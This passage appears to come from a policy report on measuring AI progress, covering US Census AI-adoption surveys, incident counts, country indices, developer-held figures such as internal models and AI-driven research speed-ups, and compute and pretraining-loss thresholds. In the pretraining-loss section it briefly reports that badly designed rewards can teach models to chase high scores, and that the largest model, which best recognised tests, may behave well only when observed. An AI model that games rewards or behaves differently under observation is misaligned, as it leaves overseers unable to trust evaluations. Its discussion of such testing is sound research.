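The OECD's planned monthly panel, or one started by a government, could get some of the benefits of both methods by recording each expert's answer before showing the group's results, asking again afterwards, and publishing both sets in every wave. The first answers would form the series. If they shifted from one wave to the next, experts would have changed their minds between waves. If only the second answers shifted, group feedback would be the more likely cause.

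## Official statistics, incident counts and country indices

Statistics offices survey firms about their current use of AI. Other bodies count reported harms or score countries on their AI policies. All of these series rely on observing AI in the world instead of testing it, and a small change in a question or counting rule can affect the results as much as a change in AI.

### The US business survey

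The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. The full sample has 1.2 million firms in six groups, and each firm receives the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers almost all US employers except farms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26 and describes the survey as an experimental product. The bureau leaves out late replies and counts a firm as a respondent if it answers even one question (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*).

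Nine in ten firms do not reply, so the estimated level of AI use could be wrong if AI users are more or less willing to answer than other firms. The trend is more reliable, provided that this difference stays about the same.

The rotation of the six groups can also make AI use appear to change when it has not. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows AI use falling from 18.9% of firms in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February. But the two figures came from different groups. The group that reported 17.5% had reported 17.3% when last surveyed, 12 weeks earlier, so its use had probably not fallen. An average of six waves avoids the problem because it includes every group once.

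### The change of wording in November 2025

On 17 November 2025, the bureau switched from asking firms about AI use "in producing goods or services" to asking about use "in any of its business functions". Both versions covered the previous two weeks. Under the old wording, use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*) to about 10% in September 2025. In the first wave under the new wording, 17.3% of firms reported using AI.

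Bonney and colleagues list production among the functions where firms least often use AI, which is why the old wording missed so much. In answers to the bureau's detailed questions, 52% of the firms that use AI reported using it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT.

The two series can't be spliced because the published results don't overlap. The old series ends in September and the new one starts in November, with a federal government shutdown in between. Two other figures give a rough idea of how much of the jump came from the change in wording. Allen calculates that use under the old wording had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or less than one point every two months. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that only about 14% of firms expected to be using AI within six months under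 the old definition. Even if all of them had been using it by November, the share under the old definition would have been about three points below 17.3%.

If normal growth would have taken the old figure to 10.7% by November, the new wording added 6.6 percentage points, or made the figure 1.6 times as high. In early October 2026 the measured rate was 24.6%. Under the old wording it would have been 18% if the new wording still added 6.6 points, or about 15% if it still made the figure 1.6 times as high. Production use could therefore have grown by five to eight points since September 2025.

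No single correction would work for every industry either. Allen reports that the change added 10.6 percentage points in professional services, an increase of 47%, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%. Those figures imply that the share of firms counted as using AI rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. A factory that used AI only to write its advertisements was not counted until November, whereas a consultancy that used AI to write documents for clients was already counted because those documents are part of what it sells.

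The change in wording also altered the results by firm size. Under the old wording, the smallest and largest firms had the highest rates. With the new wording, firms with fewer than five employees have rates similar to those of other small firms, while large firms have much higher rates.

In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of Census data in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees seemed to have dropped from about 14% in July to 12%. The chart attracted attention as a sign that big companies were losing interest in AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, repeated the analysis a year later and found that the rate for these firms had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. That is strong growth, but it was measured with the new question. It will probably never be clear whether the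 2025 dip was real or just noise, because finding out would have required a few more waves of the old question.

### "Super Intelligence"

The question changed again 11 months later, for a reason unrelated to measurement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. From 19 October the Census Bureau asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also used different examples from the 2025 question, such as "virtual SI agents for customer service". The legal definition stayed the same, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

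The new name seems to have had little effect on the main figure so far. Kent Applied's table gives 24.6% for the last wave under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two under the new one. It is better to compare each new figure with the one for the same group of firms 12 weeks earlier, which shows increases of 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points. The same comparison gave increases of 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four waves before the change, so both new figures fit the existing trend.

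However, the new name may confuse more firms. At the end of 2025, 10–11% of firms said they did not know whether they used AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share had reached 13.9% by December 2026, but no one has established that the new name caused the rise. If the additional firms, about 3% of the sample, all use AI, the bureau would now be understating use by that much. The bureau could test the effect of the new name by giving a random part of the sample the old one for a few waves.

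### Adoption in other countries

The OECD combines national surveys into an average for its member countries. By this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). The OECD describes the latest growth as a moderation. The growth rate did fall, from 63% to 42%, but the annual increase rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.0 percentage points.

To make the national results comparable, the OECD limits them to firms with ten or more employees outside financial services. It also publishes a model questionnaire for surveys of firms' use of information technology, and EU countries use a common one. The national surveys still differ, though. In the OECD's comparison, the latest figures for Canada, Japan and Switzerland date from 2023 and those for Brazil and Korea from 2024. Korea also changed the structure of its questionnaire in 2022. The average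 covers only countries with data, so it can change when a country with unusually high or low use joins or drops out.

Comparisons that use each country's own headline figure are even less like-for-like. ISED Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* reproduces a chart of G7 countries that puts the AI adoption rate at 19.75% for Germany in 2024 and 12.2% for Canada in 2025. Part of that gap may come from differences in what each country asked and whom it surveyed.

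Whether Britain or the United States appears ahead in AI use depends on whether firms or workers are counted. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that AI use among firms with ten or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the British rate was 49%, well above the American rate. But the ONS also cites a comparison by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers and 36% of British workers used AI in their jobs.

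The difference in questions may explain the contradiction. The ONS bases its figure on whether a firm uses at least one of several listed technologies, such as large language models, image processing and robotics, while the Census Bureau asks a single question. A list reminds people of things they might not think of as AI. Either approach can produce a reliable trend for one country, but the difference between the two levels is weak evidence of which country is further ahead.

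| Series | Firms covered | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, "producing goods or services" | Employers of any size, except farms | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (September 2025) |
| US, "any of its business functions" | Same | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US, "Super Intelligence" | Same | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| UK | Ten or more employees | 12% (September 2023) | 35% (June 2026) |
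| OECD average | Ten or more employees, no financial services | 8.7% (2023) | 20.2% (2025) |

Survey estimates of AI adoption depend at least as much on who answers as on what is asked. In an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, 61% used at least one AI application, but the OECD's official database gives 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The survey reached firms through online platforms, so its respondents were more digital than most, according to Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters*. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI because it has become a sign of efficiency.

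Weighting firms by employment can nearly double the measured rate of AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The first figure is more useful to a ministry that wants to help small businesses, and the second to one concerned with how many people work alongside AI. However, the second figure counts every employee of a firm even if only one department uses AI.

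### Effects on work

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| Effect on employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The two waves together are far more informative than either alone. The first wave's answers might have meant only that it was too early to see an effect, but the answers were nearly the same two years later, when more than three times as many firms reported using AI. The comparison is imperfect because the second wave began on the day the bureau broadened its definition of AI use.

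The percentages are shares of firms, so a shop that loses one assistant counts as much as a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs. A firm may also answer "no change" if it kept all its staff but stopped hiring graduates. Payroll records would show both the size of job cuts and a halt in graduate hiring, and they don't depend on a manager's view of what caused the change.

British results show job losses more clearly. Of the firms that use AI to improve their operations, 6% told the ONS that it had reduced their headcount, 1% that it had increased it, and 63% that it had not changed it. In the American data, firms that use AI in more business functions and invest more in it are also more likely to report a decrease. This correlation may not be causal, because firms that were already trying to cut costs might both adopt more AI and employ fewer people.

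The OECD's 2026 surveys cover employers and workers in 14 countries. Surveying both groups is useful because they often disagree. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. A survey of employers alone would have missed that gap. Governments planning for retraining need to know about it because workers who don't expect to lose their jobs have little reason to prepare.

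A single survey wave can show that the two sides disagree, and whether they disagree more in one country or industry than in another, but not whether the effect of AI is growing. Asking people about past years is a weak substitute for repeating the survey. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but that period covers both 2023, when few firms had AI, and 2025, when many did. Their answers might not reveal an effect that began in the last few months. The OECD could turn its surveys into a series by asking the same questions of the same kinds of firms and workers in the same countries every two years or so.

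### Counting incidents

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, lists 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news report. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event, so an event covered by 100 articles counts as one incident.

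The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software that searches news articles from around the world, picks out those that appear to describe harm or a risk of harm from AI, and groups them into events. Software can process many more articles than volunteers can and applies the same rule to all of them. But the count may jump if the OECD replaces the model that sorts the articles, just as it would if the archive's editors became less strict.

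Both counts therefore depend on press coverage. If AI caused 1,000 harmful events in each of two years, and journalists reported 23% of them in the first year and 36% in the second, the count would rise from 230 to 360 even though the number of harmful events had not changed. Some harms also rarely make the news. Someone refused a loan by a biased system may never learn that AI was involved, whereas a fake video of a politician will almost always be reported.

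Wider use raises the count too. The number of recorded incidents grew by 55% in 2025. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries grew by 42%, and if incidents had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 330. On this rough calculation, wider use accounts for most of the increase, leaving about 30 incidents to explain. But business adoption is a poor measure of exposure, since many incidents involve individuals who use AI for fraud or fake images. A count of incidents per million users or per billion requests would be much more useful, but public statistics don't include the rate per request.

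Comparing two databases can give some idea of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula would apply here:

total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

If one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 120 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000 (300 × 400 ÷ 120). The formula assumes that an incident in the first database is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. This is almost certainly false for AI incidents, because famous cases end up in both databases and obscure ones in neither, so the true total would be higher than 1,000. Repeating the calculation every year could still show whether a rising count came from more incidents or better coverage.

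Without such a check, a government can best use an incident count as a catalogue of individual cases. Officials can read the cases to spot new kinds of harm early, and one well-documented case is enough for that. It would be a mistake to judge whether a safety law is working by the yearly total, particularly if the law requires companies to report incidents, because the count would rise as soon as they complied.

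### Country indices

Governments can compare themselves with others using composite indices, which combine many indicators into one score for each country. The OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, combines 28 indicators. Its builders, like those of any composite index, had to decide how to convert different quantities to one scale, how much weight to give each, and how to add them up.

Converting to one scale is called normalisation. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

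score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose that 20% of a country's firms use AI, and that rates elsewhere run from 5% to 35%. An index that scales each country between the lowest and highest rates gives it a score of (20 − 5) / (35 − 5) = 0.5. A year later the country's rate has risen to 23%, but the highest rate has reached 50% while the lowest stays at 5%. Its score falls to 18/45, or 0.4, even though more of its firms use AI. This is defensible for a ranking, but anyone who reads the scores as a trend will get the direction wrong. Index builders can prevent this error by fixing the two ends of the scale in advance and keeping them for several editions.

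The weights in a country index can determine which country ranks first. In a hypothetical index, country A scores 0.9 for adoption and 0.3 for safeguards, and country B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If safeguards count twice as much as adoption, B leads by 0.57 to 0.50. No statistical test can determine which weighting is right, because the choice depends on what a government values.

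The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. With an ordinary average, a country can make up for weak safeguards with high adoption. A geometric average, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises imbalance and puts B ahead by 0.55 to 0.52 even with equal weights. A minister whose country has moved up three places should therefore ask whether it would also have done so under other reasonable weights.

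Comparing editions of an index is harder still, because its builders usually improve it between editions. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses what countries do to protect people's rights as AI spreads, handles this unusually carefully. Its 2026 edition does not compare countries' overall scores with those in the previous edition. It compares only matched indicators, which measure the same thing in both editions and so serve the same purpose as anchor items in a school test.

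Officials and journalists most want to know whether a country's overall score has risen, say from 40 to 48, but overall scores from different editions can't be safely compared. If a new edition adds a topic on which few countries have laws yet, nearly every overall score will fall, and governments will seem to have retreated when they were only held to a harder test. Comparing only the indicators that appear in both editions avoids this problem, but those indicators cover only subjects that were already considered important for the earlier edition. A country that has been working on a newer problem therefore gets no credit for it in the trend.

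Critics of rankings object that governments end up working on whatever is ranked. If an index awards points for having a national AI strategy, a government can easily raise its rank by publishing one, whether or not anyone carries it out. Critics usually cite the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which scored countries on their business regulations. Several governments explicitly aimed for a higher rank, and the bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data.

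Defenders reply that an index is meant to influence governments, and that a privacy law passed to gain points is still a privacy law. They add that publishing every indicator lets readers ignore the total and use only the indicators that concern them. Both replies are reasonable when the indicators measure things worth having, but much weaker when they count documents. If an index checked whether a regulator had staff, a budget and completed cases, countries would find it harder to raise their scores just by publishing something. Such an index would also cost far more to compile for every country, which is presumably why so many indices count documents.

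### How far the statistics lag behind capability

Anyone can repeat the work behind an official adoption figure, because the questionnaire, the sampling rules and the results are public. Willison rebuilt the Census chart from a spreadsheet the bureau offers for download. Official series are also more secure than most, but politics can still disrupt them. The American series lost several waves to a government shutdown, and one of its questions was reworded by presidential order.

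These series trail capability mainly because firms take time to adopt AI. Firms first have to hear of a new ability, try it, buy it and reorganise work around it. Between November 2025 and May 2026, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from about five hours to more than its tasks could reliably measure, while the share of US firms using AI rose by about three percentage points. Slow publication matters less, since the Census Bureau releases new figures every second Thursday, a few weeks after the period they describe.

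A yes-or-no question also misses most changes in how a firm uses AI after it first answers yes. A company that used a chatbot for emails in 2024 and hands whole projects to agents in 2026 gives the same answer in both years. The ONS measures depth of use by counting the kinds of AI each adopting firm uses, and the average rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. This count misses the same change, since a better language model is still one technology. In its latest wave, the ONS therefore added questions on how extensively firms use AI. Only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees said "extensively". This could become one of the survey's most useful figures once several waves have included it.

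Firms' answers to the Census Bureau's question about the next six months give some warning of changes in AI use. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that firms' expectations began to rise faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. In late 2025, firms' answers implied that about 21% would be using AI by the following May or June, close to the 20.6–21.7% recorded in those months.

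U.S. firms' expectations of their own AI use became less accurate in 2026, when they underestimated how fast it would grow. In the first months of the year, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but 24.6% were using it by early October. The pace of growth had roughly doubled, from 2.3 percentage points in the 22 weeks to early May to 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks.

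## Figures that only AI developers hold

Official statistics describe AI that firms have already bought. AI developers can see progress months earlier because they hold four kinds of figures that outsiders can't measure directly: the computing power used for each model, gains in training efficiency, the share of code and experiments that AI produces, and the test results of unreleased models.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer charted the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The chart gave a rare view of unreleased models by including three that Anthropic had so far used only internally. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the results in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the internal model from November scored 186.3, and Claude Fable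 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Leaving out internal models makes progress look slower. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Government institutes test some models before release, but a developer can use a model in its own research for months without preparing to release it.

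### Indicators of AI's part in AI research

Developers are also the only ones who know how much of their research AI already does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND report that names missing monitoring infrastructure as a gap, considers this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It proposes that companies track:

- the number and length of experiments that AI agents run
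- the share of code changes and experiments that agents write
- the agents' error rates
- the kinds of research problems that staff delegate to them
- the share of standard research engineering tasks that agents can complete.

It would add a measure of overall progress called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency. A company that doubles its computing power and makes training three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

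RAND wants the companies to calculate these indicators themselves, because outsiders would have to infer them from indirect signs. Companies could keep the data private at first but store it in a standard format, so that they could later share the indicators or aggregated results with regulators and trusted evaluators. RAND leaves open which indicators a minimal set should contain and how far companies should aggregate them. It expects individual companies to hesitate for competitive reasons, and suggests an industry commitment or a government agreement on sharing information.

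The definitions matter as much as the format. Suppose a team makes ten code changes totalling 1,000 lines, and AI writes four of the changes, which contain 900 of the lines. AI has written 40% of the changes but 90% of the lines. RAND suggests planners should reconsider their longer timelines once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, but this team could be above or below that threshold depending on which measure is used.

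A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that research has sped up by the same amount. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the speed of research. To interpret the share of code that AI writes, a regulator therefore also needs to know how researchers divide their time.

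Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a first set of such figures. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. These measurements could become the first in a series if Anthropic repeats them with the same definitions. Comparing companies would require its competitors to use those definitions too.

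Surveys of a company's own staff are weaker evidence. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk, but based its view on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could see only in summary.

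### A factor of almost two

Six months later, Anthropic described the same figure more precisely in private than in public. In its published risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. In the unpublished version, its best estimate was a factor of slightly under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

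The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup in progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment of the company, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

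In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence hid this uncertainty where a small difference had consequences, though it may have been an honest reading of the company's central estimate. Readers could learn this only because METR had seen both versions.

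METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in model improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Even with inside data, separating the contribution of AI from that of more staff and chips is largely a matter of judgement.

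### Why outsiders misjudge training compute

Laws and indicators often use training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, as a substitute for capability. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. When a developer doesn't publish the figure, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

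Suppose analysts believe that a company trained a model for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40% of that. They would estimate 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company actually used 30,000 chips for 60 days at 30%, the true figure is 4.7 × 10^25. Each of the three guesses is no more than 1.5 times the true value, but together they make the estimate 2.7 times the true figure and wrongly place the model above a 10^26 threshold.

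Real estimates have differed by more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that some put one xAI training run at 10^27 FLOP and others at close to 10^26. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls its figures for developers' total computing power more tentative than Epoch AI's standard data.

Kaplan states that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic made a similar correction in 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) posted the writer's note.

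The new statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may still exceed the line. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, makes this point and guesses that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 exceeded it. The original post says that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Leaving out that stage therefore can't explain a low figure.

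If the statement is correct, some published trends in training compute are wrong, and so are the efficiency estimates that depend on them. An analyst who thinks a model used three times as much compute as it did will overstate how much of its ability came from hardware rather than better methods. Anyone who uses such a series should mark which points come from developers and which are outside estimates, and revise the estimates when developers publish new figures.

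### A threshold that efficiency erodes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding that number in any single training run. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into running experiments and producing training data.

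A fixed threshold loses its grip at a rate that depends on efficiency. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, lowering the threshold tenfold buys this much time:

years = log(10) / log(g)

If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still include it in 2026, but not in 2027. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the lower threshold would extend coverage by only one year.

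Anthropic has called for a training compute threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that Anthropic's draft bill, which used this threshold, would eventually affect much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company had put its published policy ideas into legal language because congressional offices wanted to see them in that form (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The lower threshold covers capable models that the old one misses, but as training gets cheaper it will also cover companies far from the frontier. A rule could avoid some of this by combining compute with revenue or test results.

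### Pretraining loss as a shared indicator

Kaplan wrote the December paper in reply to a proposal from OpenAI to track progress by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss shows how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same result as e^loss. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.14 and a typical probability of 47% for the correct token. An unreleased OpenAI model from November reached a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 48%.

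OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss series in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The series has several features of a good indicator. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

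Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the new pace, and almost a year and a half at the old one. An annual report would be too slow to warn a government if the new pace continued.

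Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as the figures that 机器之心 gives for older models show:

| Model | Pretraining loss, by its developer's measure | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
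| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. It could also push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. Anthropic supports this worry with misbehaviour scores for four recent models. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only when observed.

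The table can't show which company is ahead in pretraining. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. If one model splits a word into three tokens and another into four, and both predict the whole word equally well, with a total loss of 3, the first has a loss of 1 per token and the second 0.75. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

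### What Anthropic proposes, and what it stands to gain

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a combined capability score after all training, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much of the work humans still check. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Several measures are harder to distort than one number, but they may not give a single answer about when to slow down, so someone has to decide in advance what to do when they conflict.

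Anthropic would be subject to any limit built on these measures, and its position fits its interests. A naive comparison of loss per token would put its models closer to a common limit than OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has the opposite interest in a limit on loss. Anthropic calculates its preferred capability score itself, and in the December charts it tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. A lower compute threshold would also extend large developers' existing duties to competitors.

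Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone doesn't depend much on trust in Anthropic, because outsiders can test GPT-4.5 and o3. Accepting the statement about training compute does require that trust, because no outsider can confirm it from a released model. The statement's main effect is also to weaken confidence in a rule that applies to Anthropic.

### What the American laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law lists what these documents should contain but sets no common tests or units. Readers can therefore check whether a company has reported, but they can't combine the reports into a trend. Developers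 may redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The duty to publish a report applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. If most new Claude models fall below that threshold, Anthropic could lawfully stop publishing reports on them, and the public record would then omit models that advanced the frontier.

Under SB 53, large developers send California's emergency services office a private summary of risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. This is the closest the law currently comes to a regular series. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of serious safety incidents. This will create a regular public series, but as with other incident counts, the figures will also rise when reporting improves. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to influence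 AI policy elsewhere, so if the state adopts a standard reporting form, other jurisdictions could adopt it too.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The frameworks describe a company's policies, so they won't show how fast its models are improving. Analysts could count the incident reports, but they shouldn't add the total to California's, because the same incident may appear in both.

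Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could provide the regularly repeated measurements that the other laws lack, but only if auditors ask every company the same questions each year and publish the answers in comparable form. An audit that finds a company has followed its own framework would not show whether its models improved faster than in the year before.

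### The EU code and the Hiroshima framework

The closest thing to a standard form for reporting these figures is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories all fill in the same model documentation form, with items including training compute, training time and energy use. They keep the form up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

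Signatories also send the AI Office a safety report before they release a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The public gets at most a summary. The AI Office could therefore build a series on training compute that nobody outside it could reproduce, and publish yearly totals or ranges without identifying any company's model. The series would not include the indicator that RAND considers most important, the share of research that AI performs, because the form doesn't cover it.

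The OECD launched the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Every participating organisation answers the same questionnaire, which covers seven areas, including identifying risks, securing models, marking AI-generated content and investing in safety research. The OECD publishes the answers online and expects organisations to update them yearly.

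Twenty organisations took part in the first round, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to Japanese telecoms companies, according to the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Readers can place two companies' answers to the same question side by side, but most answers are descriptions in the company's own words. If one company writes that it tests models "regularly" and another that it does so "before major releases", readers cannot tell which tests more often. A change in a company's answer from one year to the next could reflect a new practice or a different person writing the answer.

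The framework could produce a time series if the OECD added a few questions with numerical answers, such as how many models a company tested before using them internally, and kept the wording fixed. Because participation is voluntary, the OECD should also report trends for a matched panel of companies that answered in both years.

### Secrecy, gaming and the proposed remedies

Companies have a real reason to keep their figures secret, because competitors could learn from them which methods work. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors would also worsen the problem that governments want to monitor. But companies decide for themselves what to withhold. OpenAI published its loss series, even though doing so gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, because Pachocki judged shared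 safety measures more urgent.

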